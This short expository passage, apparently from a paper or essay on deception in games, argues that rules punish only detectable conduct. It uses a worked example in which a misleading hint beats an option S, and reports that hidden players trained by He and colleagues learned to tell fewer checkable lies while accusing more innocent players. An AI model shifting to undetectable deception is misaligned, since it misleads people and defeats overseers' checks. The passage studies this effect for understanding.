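Rules can punish only detectable conduct. If the opponent can expose a false statement but not a misleading hint, and the hint gives a 0.66 chance of winning, the hint becomes the best opening, ahead of S at 0.62. Similarly, the hidden players trained by He and colleagues came to tell fewer checkable lies and accuse more innocent players.
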